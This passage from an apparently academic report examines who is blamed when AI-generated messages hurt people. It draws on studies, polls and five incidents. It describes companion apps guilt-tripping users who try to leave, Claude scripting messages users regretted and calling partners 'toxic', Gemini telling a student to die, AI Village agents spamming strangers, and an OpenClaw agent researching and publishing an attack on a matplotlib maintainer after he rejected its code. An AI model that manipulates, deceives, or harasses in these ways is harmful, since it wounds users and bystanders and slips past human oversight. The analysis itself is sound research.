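A company's influence is easier to see when researchers test several apps in the same situation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the users, although the abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells". It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a prepared goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers checked whether the reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay, for example by suggesting that leaving would hurt the chatbot.

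| App | Manipulative replies, out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%. Every conversation was short and new, so the test doesn't cover people who have talked to the same companion for months.

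De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in only 11.5% of 20,810 real conversations on Flourish and 23% of 2,650 on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If people said goodbye that often on the other five apps, and the apps responded as they did in the test, roughly 4 to 9% of conversations would include a manipulative farewell.

Flourish's score matters most for judging fault. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a commercial one. If its companion can let people leave without making them feel guilty, the other companies could probably have prevented most of these replies.

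This does not prove that the companies wanted clingy goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues argue that some platforms exploit farewells, and note that the apps earn more when users stay longer. But a model trained on romantic fiction might write such goodbyes without anyone asking it to. The companies could still be negligent, because any of them could cheaply run the same test on its own app.

Users who create characters may share the responsibility. The researchers chatted with popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters. Someone who creates a possessive boyfriend character for strangers to talk to acts as a small-scale deployer, though the platform still decides what the character can do when someone wants to leave.

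De Freitas and colleagues also tested how these replies affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got one of six replies. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional company's app and rated from 0 to 100 how liable the company should be and how much it deserved to be sued.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Company liable | Deserves to be sued |
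|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 58 | 17 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 64 | 17 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 76 | 31 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 76 | 37 |

The promise of "one more thing" kept people longest but did not significantly raise either rating of the company, while the needy and threatening replies raised both. People seem to have reacted more to the attitude they saw in a message than to how effective it was. If companies rely on complaints to find manipulative messages, they would remove the crude ones and keep the most effective one.

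The liability ratings need some caution. Even the neutral goodbye got 58, although there was nothing wrong with it, so some participants were probably judging companion apps in general.

### Messages that users regretted sending

People also use general chatbots to write to each other. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and outsiders could hardly have got access to so many private chats. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models classify and summarise the conversations.

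They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone holding false beliefs, making value judgments that are not really their own, or acting in ways that do not fit their values. A footnote extends this to actions others take on the person's behalf, so the text to Dana's brother would count if she wanted him at the wedding.

Among the 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand showed a severe risk of any given kind. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% of those on software development. About 270 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that users had actually acted against their values.

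One group of about 50 cases is especially relevant. Users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to romantic interests, relatives and former partners, and many regretted it at once. Some of the messages led to worse arguments, and some recipients blocked the sender. In a summary of these cases, some users say of their message that "it wasn't me", some wish they had trusted their own judgment, and others accuse Claude of making them act stupidly. (A model wrote the summary, so it may not match what users actually wrote.)

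These reactions assign fault differently. A user who writes "it wasn't me" is denying that the message expressed their feelings. Someone who wishes they had trusted their own judgment is blaming themselves, and only the last group is blaming Claude. None of the reactions in the summary mentions Anthropic.

Unlike Dana, these users could read the message and decide whether to send it. If carelessness is enough for blame, as Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue, many of them deserve some. But Anthropic's share could also be large, since it trains Claude and runs the service. In some conversations, Claude supplied romantic messages word for word over 50 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. A company can foresee that users will send messages unchanged when they are written for that purpose.

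Users' ratings make this harder to correct. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with at least a moderate risk of disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, but ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. A developer that trains its models on ratings could therefore reward the scripts that some users later regret. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts. It neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies. Anthropic would struggle to argue that the risk is unforeseeable now that its own researchers have published these results.

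The logs also leave out several groups of people:

- The recipients never appear, so nobody knows what they thought of the messages or whether they suspected a machine.
- Some users probably regretted a message and never told Claude, which is one reason Sharma and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound.
- An early filter removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent. Someone who asked Claude for the cruellest possible message to an ex would probably not be in the data, although such a user deserves more blame than anyone in it.

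Claude could also mislead people about messages that humans wrote. The distorted beliefs it encouraged were most often about what somebody else thought or felt. In some conversations it called users' partners "narcissistic" or "toxic" after hearing only one side. If Dana's brother had pasted her text into a chatbot and asked what she meant, the answer might have confirmed that she had rejected him.

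### "You can always just walk away"

These logs contain little about how people assign fault. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, asked 28 people about fault in video interviews. They looked at seven invented ChatGPT conversations and said whether the AI had behaved well or badly. In one, a person who has had a rough day asks for a confidence boost, and the chatbot suggests that they may be a flop and that others might find them exhausting.

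Only 16 of the 28 participants called this bad behaviour. Some objected to the cruelty, and one described it as "punching down". Others objected that the chatbot had not done what the person asked, which is closer to a complaint about a faulty product. A few thought it might not be a moral issue, because people should not use an AI as a therapist.

Participants also blamed the humans in every scenario. "You can always just walk away," said one, who found it strange that anyone would keep arguing with a machine. Another said that a chatbot's dishonesty was "a problem with the programmer". Experienced users often criticised the person's prompt. Participants blamed the user and programmer least when the chatbot told someone to write a paper without any logic. Several took this as a sign that the chatbot was broken or hacked.

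Walking away is reasonable advice for someone in a pointless argument with ChatGPT, but it is less helpful on a companion app, where trying to leave can trigger the manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 chats in which participants had replied to a manipulative farewell. About three quarters repeated that they wanted to go, and 43% answered politely, as if the chatbot had feelings to protect. One told it, "You take care of yourself too". The advice doesn't help Dana's brother either, because he had no reason to think he was talking to a machine and the text hurt him as soon as he read it.

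The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common those reasons are. The sample was small and leaned liberal, and one researcher did all the analysis. Participants were also judging an imaginary user's experience rather than their own, which makes it easier to call someone silly for staying in a conversation.

### What surveys ask about responsibility

Surveys reach many more people, but they often include questions about harm and none about fault. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) reports that Americans are more likely to say chatbots hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress, although many are unsure.

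For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI for emotional or social purposes. They asked how often people feel worse or judged after talking to AI, but not whom they hold responsible. In the previous six months, 83% of these users had used ChatGPT and only 8% had used Character.AI, so studies of companion apps miss most of the people who turn to AI for company. Only 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them. For the rest, the tone came mainly from the companies' choices and the conversation itself, which weakens the claim that users asked for the treatment they got.

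Four polls come closer to the question of fault. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, published its *National Tracking Poll* in 2025. DOAR, a consultancy that advises trial lawyers, surveyed people who could serve on a jury (2026). The other two are the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* and a British YouGov poll about AI systems that broke into other organisations' computers during testing.

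| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ARI, 2,076 US voters | If a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves or others, and they do, "should the company that created the chatbot be held accountable?" | 68% strongly agree, 19% somewhat agree |
| DOAR, 1,010 US adults | Whether companies that own chatbots should bear responsibility when these play a role in a suicide | Two thirds say yes |
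| Institute for Family Studies, Americans | Whether families should be able to sue if an AI company's products contributed to harms such as suicide or addiction in their child | 90% agree |
| YouGov, British public | Who bears the most responsibility for the break-ins | 56% the company that built and deployed the system, 14% individual researchers or engineers |

The surveys clearly show wide support for holding companies responsible, but the wording of the questions matters. In its question, ARI took for granted that the chatbot encouraged the harm and mentioned no party except the company. Someone who strongly agrees might also blame the user, or a parent who ignored the warning signs. DOAR's lower figure may partly reflect its weaker phrase, since a chatbot can "play a role" in a death without encouraging it. People can also support a family's right to sue without thinking the family should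 win.

YouGov's poll compared several parties, but its main answer combined building the system with deploying it, and the published answers include neither the AI nor a user. The poll therefore can't show how the public would divide responsibility between the developer of Dana's assistant and the company that made the app.

People seem less inclined to blame a company that only carries the content. In Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026), 1,000 adults ranked four parties by their responsibility for harmful political content from AI systems. Only 12% ranked the platform where the content appeared as most responsible. In Dana's case, the closest equivalent is the messaging service that delivered the text, and her brother would probably never think of blaming it.

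All these polls deal with severe harm, politics or computer security. People might hold a company responsible for a death and still expect families to sort out a hurtful text themselves.

DOAR also found that people who were more familiar with AI were less likely to hold companies responsible, and that older people were more likely to do so. These two findings may partly overlap, because in Rainie and Husser's survey 38% of people aged 30 to 49 used AI for emotional or social purposes, compared with 14% of those over 65. But Banks's experienced users also tended to criticise the prompt. Perhaps people who have learned to get good answers from a chatbot assume anyone who gets a bad one has made a mistake.

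### Whether users blame as experimental participants do

In Malle and colleagues' theory, blame begins when someone notices that something bad has happened. Participants in experiments always notice the harm because the story describes it, but real users often don't. Most of the Claude users who had acted on false beliefs went on believing them, and conversations with signs of such beliefs got better ratings than average. So real users probably assign blame less often than the experiments suggest.

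When users do notice, many react as if the chatbot had meant what it wrote. One person complained on the Replika forum, "My Replika cheated on me and she liked it". Participants in the experiments similarly said that a robot had lied or knew what it was doing. However, people who join a Replika forum may be unusually willing to treat a chatbot as a person, and some may still be role-playing when they post.

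Blaming the chatbot does not always protect the company. One user, whose Replika kept making sexual advances after the user had refused, wrote, "They need to be taught about consent", which implies that somebody should have taught them. Anger over such messages led Luka, Replika's developer, to cut back erotic role-play, although Zhang and colleagues report that it restored the feature for some users a month later.

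The sources differ most clearly in how often people mention the company. The regretful Claude users blamed Claude or themselves, while most people in the polls hold companies responsible. The two groups may not really disagree, because a user in the middle of a chat sees only their own words and the chatbot's, whereas the pollsters mentioned the company in the question. Carro and Lagnado's participants likewise gave a negligent developer the most blame for a hacking that the AI had chosen, but only after the researchers wrote that developer into the story. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by asking people who had just received a hurtful message from a real system to rate each party's responsibility separately.

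It would also need to include people like Dana's brother. A study of the app's users would miss him, and he would have no reason to post on a forum about chatbots. Researchers are most likely to hear about someone like him if he finds out what happened and complains in public.

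## Five documented incidents and who answered for them

When someone complains in public about a message from an AI system, reporters ask who was behind it, and the people and companies involved have to decide how to respond. These incidents therefore show more about who answers for such messages than chat logs or surveys do. The five cases below are ordered from most to least human involvement. In the first, three people signed a condolence email, and in the last, an agent published a personal attack that probably nobody ordered or read beforehand.

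### A condolence email with a credit line

On 16 February 2023, the office for equity, diversity and inclusion at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its community about that month's shooting at Michigan State University, which killed three students and injured five others. The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the email called for a "safe and inclusive environment" and mentioned Peabody only once. It also referred to "recent Michigan shootings", although there had been only one. According to HuffPost's *Vanderbilt University uses ChatGPT email after MSU shooting*, the office described the text in small print at the bottom as a "paraphrase from OpenAI's Chat GPT AI language model".

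Two deans, Nicole Joseph and Hasina Mohyuddin, signed the email with a graduate assistant. Either dean could have rewritten it or held it back. The office had skipped the college's usual review, which might also have caught the problem.

Students objected more to the lack of effort than to the wording. Bethanie Stauffer, a recent graduate, saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about togetherness "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself". Joseph Sexton, a senior, asked whether the office would do the same after a student's death. None of the people The Vanderbilt Hustler quoted blamed OpenAI.

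Another senior, Jackson Davis, was disappointed but not surprised. He thought universities already put out "milquetoast, mealymouthed statements" after tragedies, and he called the email a "mask-off moment". His point weakens the comparison with a friend's condolences, because an official email may express very little of anyone's feelings even when staff write every word. Still, most readers seem to have expected that someone had at least thought about the victims.

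The note also made people wonder whether AI had written other messages. The newspaper took a separate email about the shooting from the dean of students and ran it through OpenAI's detection tool, which rated it unlikely to be AI-generated. That was weak reassurance, since OpenAI warned that the tool correctly flagged only 26% of AI-written text.

Joseph apologised the next day. She still believed in the email's message of inclusivity, but wrote that using ChatGPT in a time of sorrow "contradicts the values that characterize Peabody College". She admitted to delegating something she should have done herself, but not to insincerity. A day later the college's dean, Camilla Benbow, offered "heartfelt apologies" and said she had not known about the email before it went out. The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI deans to temporarily step back following ChatGPT-crafted message* (2023) reports that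 Benbow also announced a review, during which Joseph and Mohyuddin would step back from their posts.

Deans Nicole Joseph and Hasina Mohyuddin returned on 11 April, after 52 days. One student told The Vanderbilt Hustler that those responsible "were appropriately punished" (*Peabody EDI deans Nicole Joseph, Hasina Mohyuddin reinstated after utilizing ChatGPT*, 2023). The university's chancellor called the episode a "wake-up call" and stressed that staff are instructed not to write community messages with AI (*Chancellor Diermeier calls ChatGPT-crafted response to MSU shooting unfortunate*, The Vanderbilt Hustler, 2023).

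The office got into trouble because it disclosed its use of AI in the email's small print. Without that disclosure, readers would probably have taken the email for an ordinary bland statement, as Zhu and Molnar's experiments on undisclosed AI use suggest.

### A break-up in ten words

In October 2024, a New York app developer called Nick Spreen was trying a test version of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features. On his birthday that month, it condensed several texts from his girlfriend into one notification that read, "No longer in a relationship; wants belongings from the apartment."

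In this case the AI shortened the message on the recipient's phone. Spreen's girlfriend chose her own words and meant to end the relationship, but she had no way of knowing that his phone would summarize them. Spreen could have turned the summaries off. Apple, as both developer and deployer, could have excluded personal messages from the feature.

Shibu reports in *'Unreal and Dystopian'* that Spreen said the texts themselves were more personal and that the summary added a distance that "wasn't a bad thing". But getting an AI overview of a break-up also felt "unreal and dystopian" to him. TechSpot (2024) judged the summary truthful, while Disotto (2024) complained in *'No longer in a relationship; wants belongings from the apartment'* that such summaries lack human empathy.

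Nobody seems to have apologised, and it is hard to say who owed Spreen an apology. His former girlfriend may have the better complaint. She had written something more personal, but until he read beyond the notification, she seemed to have ended the relationship in a businesslike tone.

Some of Apple's other summaries were false. According to TrendWatching, one man's phone summarised his mother's message about a hard hike as an attempted suicide. TechIssuesToday's *Apple Intelligence funeral email mishap* describes a Reddit user whose phone summarised an email about a relative's funeral as "critically ill". Both stories come from social media posts, so they are weak evidence, but errors in news alerts are better documented. In December 2024 the feature generated a false alert under the BBC's name that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing the head of an American health insurer, had shot himself.

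The BBC complained that month. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* (2025) reports that Apple did not respond until January, when it promised to make the role of AI clearer. After more criticism, it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. An Apple spokesperson said the company was "working on improvements".

For all other apps, Apple kept the summaries and put them in italics. So the BBC got the feature withdrawn, but Apple would still summarize personal messages like the one from a mother whose text about a hike had been turned into a suicide attempt. Apple had put false words under her name just as it had under the BBC's. One could defend the different treatment because a false headline reaches many people and a son can open his mother's message in seconds, though those seconds could be awful.

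Apple later restored news summaries in iOS 26 with a warning in red, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reports that summarised news alerts now have a footer naming Apple Intelligence. Its writer used to notice about one wrong summary a week across all his apps, and could not recall any since the change.

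*On-Device Foundational Biases* (AI Forensics, 2026) suggests that the problem has not gone away. In its tests, Apple's model summarised 900 deliberately ambiguous social situations. In 15% of them, the model added an association that was not in the text, usually a stereotypical one. A Google model a third of the size did this in 6%. Ordinary texts are less ambiguous, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. But the smaller model made fewer such mistakes, so Apple could probably have avoided some of them.

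### "Please die"

In 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults. Gemini answered several questions normally, but replied to one about households without parents with a paragraph addressed to "you and only you". The paragraph called him "a burden on society" and ended with "Please die. Please."

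Reddy told CBS News (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*) that the message "seemed very direct" and scared him for more than a day. His sister Sumedha, who was sitting next to him, posted the exchange on Reddit.

It is unusually clear that Google could have prevented this message, because it both trained the model and ran the service. There was no separate deployer to share the blame, and no person read the reply before Reddy did. He said he had done nothing to provoke it. Some Reddit users suspected a hidden trick, and FOX Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'* reports that Google could not rule out a malicious attempt to elicit the reply. Anyone who deliberately elicited it would share the blame, but nothing in the coverage shows that anyone did.

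Google told CBS News that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", that this response broke its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. It told Information Age, for *Please die: Google's AI abuses grad student*, that this appeared to be an isolated incident and that it was working to stop people from sharing or continuing the conversation. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* quotes much the same statement from X. None of these published statements includes an apology.

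The reply that Google called "non-sensical" was grammatical and easy to understand. Google may have meant that nobody intended it, which is almost certainly true. In Strawson's terms, Reddy then has no ill will to resent. That excuses the message, but it doesn't settle whether Google had been careful enough. By saying that models sometimes do this, Google also conceded that it knew about the general risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would count that knowledge as part of a case for blame.

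Experts interviewed by Information Age drew different lessons. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, pointed out that Google had put a lot of effort into preventing such output and still failed, which makes it harder to accuse the company of not trying. Niusha Shafiabady, another academic, said that nobody can fully predict such software and that users can control their own responses. That advice is reasonable for most people, but it would not have helped the reader the Reddys had in mind, someone "alone and in a bad mental place".

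The failure may also have been less isolated than Google suggested. PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm* describes screenshots in which a user answers the message with "But I don't want to" and Gemini drafts a reply saying that it would be best for everyone if the user died. This user may have been continuing Reddy's shared conversation, in which the first hostile message made another more likely. That would explain why Google wanted to block the conversation. It would also mean that the safety filters had let through a second message at least as dangerous as the first.

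Reddy compared the incident to a threat from a person, which might have repercussions. The comparison is only partly fair. People fear a threat partly because the speaker might carry it out, but Gemini could not, and no person had meant the message. A message telling someone to die can still be dangerous even if nobody means it, and several families have sued chatbot companies over deaths.

### Thank-you notes nobody wanted

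AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents, each with a computer and an email account, pursue goals set by a small non-profit called Sage. On 22 December 2025, Sage asked ten agents to do "random acts of kindness", as many and as wonderful as possible. An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own record, reproduces the full instruction.

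On Christmas Day an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, one of the designers of the Go programming language. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, the programmer Willison (2025) reconstructed what happened from the project's logs. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change, which exposes the author's email. Over the next six minutes it filled in a subject line, typed six paragraphs and clicked "Send", then checked that the number of sent emails had gone from 58 to 59. The log entries Willison quotes include much about which buttons to click but nothing about whether Pike would want the email.

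The email was polite and mostly about Pike's achievements. It thanked him for showing that good solutions often come from "removing complexity rather than adding it". A notice at the bottom identified the sender as an AI system. Pike posted an obscene reply online and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

Pike addressed his post to "you people". He first attacked the AI industry for its spending and its effect on the planet and society, then objected to the insult of having machines thank him for simplicity. So he did not blame the agent. A friendlier email would not have helped, because thanks get their value from someone's gratitude, and nobody here was grateful. If a human stranger had sent the same six paragraphs, he might have found them a little stiff but been pleased.

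Some people complained to the agent rather than to the people responsible. Dan Abramov, another programmer, told it that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked it to confirm that it had discussed this with the others. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied, "Stop." The organisers had asked for proof that recipients appreciated the acts of kindness, but the agents mostly collected proof that they had sent their messages. According to AI Digest, by Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts of kindness and had one confirmed warm reply, from the owner of a chair-caning business. A Claude model wrote this part of the record, and the site warns that it may contain mistakes.

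Sage could have stopped the emails at any time, and it had good reason to expect them. In November it had reported that its agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, most of which contained factual errors. Adam Binksmith, who helped create the project, admitted that "we probably should have made this prompt change sooner". By 26 December the organisers had told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first, and soon also banned unsolicited comments and code contributions on GitHub.

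That response was fast and fairly candid, but the parts of it that Willison quotes contain no apology. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. That was probably true for each recipient, but Pike hadn't complained about lost time. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, Hawking mocked Binksmith for calling Pike's fury "a strong negative experience".

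Willison thinks only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time. He first assumed the organisers should have disabled the email accounts, then realised that agents with a web browser could register new ones elsewhere. The new rule therefore depended on the agents following it.

He also noticed that some people were angry with Anthropic, because the emails were signed "Claude Opus 4.5". Anthropic had trained the model but had nothing to do with the experiment. The signature made the company something of a moral crumple zone. Signing the emails "an automated message from Sage" would have avoided this.

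Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* sympathises with Pike but points out that he designed one of the earliest bots to post generated text, on the discussion network Usenet, more than forty years ago. Many readers thought a real person had written its posts, so the bot was in this respect more deceptive than the email Pike received, which was identified as AI-generated. But the bot posted to a public forum, while the email arrived in Pike's own inbox on Christmas morning.

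### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to its code, and he rejected it. The agent then researched him and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog. A link preserved on Longterm Wiki dates the post to 11 February and gives its title as "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) quotes the agent's explanation for the rejection: "It's insecurity, plain and simple."

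The real reasons, as Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, were that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code and that he had written up this task to give beginners practice. Writing the description had taken him longer than the fix would have. The maintainers later decided that the change was not worth making anyway.

The agent's anonymous operator came forward about a week later and described the arrangement:

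1. The operator ran the agent with OpenClaw, software that lets language models act on a computer for long periods. It had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's personal data.
2. OpenClaw agents read a personality file called SOUL.md. This one contained the line "Your a scientific programming God!" as well as "Have strong opinions", "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It also had a rule against being "an asshole" and leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game."
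3. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.
4. The agent had instructions to find and fix bugs in scientific software, check regularly for replies, and blog often about its work. The operator could then read the blog instead of getting messages.
5. The operator's own messages were usually five to ten words long. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the usual answer was "you respond, dont ask me".

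The machine's isolation protected the operator from the agent, but there was no similar safeguard for anyone else. The last instruction matters most for blame because the agent was reporting comments to someone who could have stepped in but instead told it to stop asking.

Shambaugh finds the personality file remarkable mainly for how tame it is. Nobody had tried to trick the models into ignoring their safety training, and the file contained no instruction to be malicious. This helps the operator's case a little, since few people would read "Be funny" and "Don't stand down" and foresee a researched attack on a named volunteer. But the operator could easily have foreseen some public quarrel. Maintainers reject code all the time, and this agent had a blog, a file full of encouragement to push back, and no one checking its posts.

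The operator denies having ordered the attack or read it before publication. (One clause of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably with a "not" missing.) When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator answered, "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator has not explained why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* confirms the main points of the set-up and reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh, who called the apology "half-hearted".

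The operator's inaction during those six days is harder to excuse than the post itself. The operator may not have known beforehand what the agent would write, but knew afterwards that the post had caused an uproar. The operator could have taken it down or switched the agent off, but did neither. The agent published its own apology within days, but the attack stayed online.

The operator is anonymous and has not released full logs, so the account could be false. Shambaugh gives his odds for each of three explanations.

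| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | What the operator would be to blame for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without direction | 75% | A careless set-up, and leaving the agent running |
| The operator ordered the post, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The attack itself |
| A human wrote it, or prompted a chatbot by hand, and posed as an agent | 5% | The attack, and pretending that an agent did it |

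Shambaugh therefore thinks there is about a one in four chance that a human intended the attack. He bases the first explanation largely on timing and style. He found that the account had been active for 59 hours without a real break, and that the post appeared eight hours in. He thinks the post was too long, and came too quickly, for someone to have researched and written it by hand. The operator's statement also has spelling mistakes and a wandering style that the agent's posts lack. However, the operator could have sent instructions at any point in those 59 hours, and had a reason to play down any involvement afterwards. The percentages are an informed guess by the person who was attacked.

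Under the first explanation, the operator may have written the combative lines, and the misspellings in some of them suggest a person did. But the agent may also have added some itself, since OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for agents to edit it as they "learn who you are". The operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" appeared. If that is true, the operator had less control over the wording, but still chose to run an agent that could rewrite its own instructions while nobody read them.

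Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters little, because easy, untraceable harassment is a danger either way. He is probably right when it comes to preventing the next attack. But the degree of autonomy matters a lot when assigning blame. Carro and Lagnado's participants, for example, blamed Henry far more when he had ordered the crime.

The agent's account later posted a comment arguing that "the operator is responsible" is too simple, because a boss can discipline or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little to an agent except add a line to its instructions. Shambaugh found the comment confused, and its conclusion doesn't follow. If an agent is hard to correct afterwards, its operator has more reason to be careful beforehand. An operator can also switch an agent off, which is roughly what happened. Shambaugh asked the operator to do so, and the account then became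 inactive.

Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked straight to its blog. The post attacking him read like a complaint from someone a gatekeeper had treated unfairly, and many people sympathise with that. Its apparent intent led some readers to put part of the blame on him.

The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that a reporter's AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and accepted responsibility. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working properly, because readers knew whom to be unhappy with. After the agent's attack, he had no named person to complain to. The agent switched between several models, so it was also hard to tell which one had generated the post or which developer to ask about it.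 He now wants rules that would make agents identifiable and their operators traceable and liable.

### Harsh words and mild consequences

| Incident | What the message seemed to express | Who answered in public | Published apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | Sympathy | Two deans within two days, then the chancellor | Yes |
| Apple | Indifference to a break-up; false news in other alerts | Nobody for the break-up; Apple for the news alerts, after weeks | None reported |
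| Gemini | Hatred | Google | None reported |
| AI Village | Gratitude | A co-creator, within about a day | None reported |
| MJ Rathbun | A grievance | An anonymous operator, after about a week | Yes, though Shambaugh found it half-hearted |

The tone of a message was a poor guide to what happened to the people behind it. Two named people lost their posts for 52 days over a bland email about inclusivity, while nobody at Google is publicly known to have faced consequences for a message telling a student to die. This difference may seem fair because people chose to send only the first message. It would be worrying as a pattern, though, because organisations would risk less when software sends messages without review than when staff put their names to them.

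Whether a message appeared intentional seems to have affected how recipients felt more than whom they blamed. Reddy was frightened because the message seemed aimed at him, yet he wanted technology companies held accountable. Pike was furious with people, even though the message thanked him. Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward even after the agent had published an apology. These reactions are closer to the polls, in which most people held companies responsible, than to the experiments in which participants gave the AI a large share of the blame.

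The apologies came from individuals who had arguably done something wrong themselves. Google said a policy had been broken and Apple promised improvements, but neither apologised. Their lawyers may have worried that an apology would look like an admission, or it may be hard to apologise for a sentence that no employee wrote. But Benbow apologised for the Vanderbilt email within two days, although she had not written or seen it.

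### What five hand-picked cases cannot show

One incident is enough to prove that something can happen, and the Pike email proves that a friendly message can give offence. But five cases can't show how often these problems occur, because nobody knows how many summaries, replies and agent emails caused no trouble. They also can't show that less human involvement leads to fewer apologies, because the cases also differ in the year, the seriousness of the harm, and whether the sender already knew the recipient. For example, a university that sees the same students every day has reasons to apologise that a search company lacks.

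The evidence for these incidents is uneven. The operator's story depends on an unverified statement, and Google never published its investigation of the Gemini reply. One quotation is also attributed to different people. A senior called Laith Kayat first gave The Vanderbilt Hustler the "sick and twisted irony" line as his own, and the newspaper later corrected the attribution to Stauffer. HuffPost and CBS News both attribute it to Kayat.

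Publicity also determines which incidents anyone can study. Pike is famous in his field, Shambaugh had a blog and the skill to investigate an agent, and Spreen's post got more than four million views. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which lists the Gemini reply as *Incident 845*, help preserve such cases, but someone still has to notice and report them. The companies might also respond differently to complaints no journalist is asking about.

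In all five cases, the person who complained knew AI was involved. The Vanderbilt and AI Village emails disclosed it, Spreen and Reddy were using the software themselves, and Shambaugh had recognised the agent before it attacked him. A case like that of Dana's brother, who suspects nothing, would probably never reach a newspaper or a database.

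## Liability rules for emotional harm caused by generated text

Scott Shambaugh wants rules that would make the operators of AI agents liable for what their agents publish. Courts can already order people to pay for harm they cause, but nobody can sue an operator they can't identify. And courts readily award money for a broken leg or a dented car but rarely for emotional harm alone, which is often the only kind a hurtful message causes.

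### Why hurt feelings rarely bring compensation

Almost everyone is insulted, snubbed or left by a partner at some point, and courts could not handle a claim for each occasion. Distress is also hard to verify, because there is usually no equivalent of an X-ray and a judge has to rely on the claimant's word. One careless sentence can upset thousands of readers, so the damages could be far out of proportion to the fault. People also need some freedom to say unkind things, including to relatives.

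Courts usually compensate distress only when it comes with some other harm. A pedestrian who breaks a leg when a car hits them can recover money for pain and anxiety as well as the hospital bill, but one who jumps clear and sleeps badly for a week usually gets nothing.

These reasons for limiting liability justify excluding trivial claims much better than serious ones. Being cut off by a sister can hurt for longer than a sprained ankle, and a doctor can diagnose depression. Many legal systems partly reflect this by compensating mental harm that amounts to an illness, but they leave victims of lesser harm uncompensated, however careless the other side was.

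### What a claimant has to prove

The details vary between countries and between American states, but these are the main claims someone could bring over a generated message.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | State of mind that matters | Who might be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct that causes severe distress | The defendant's intention or, in the US, recklessness | A user who ordered a cruel message, or a company that knowingly ignored the danger |
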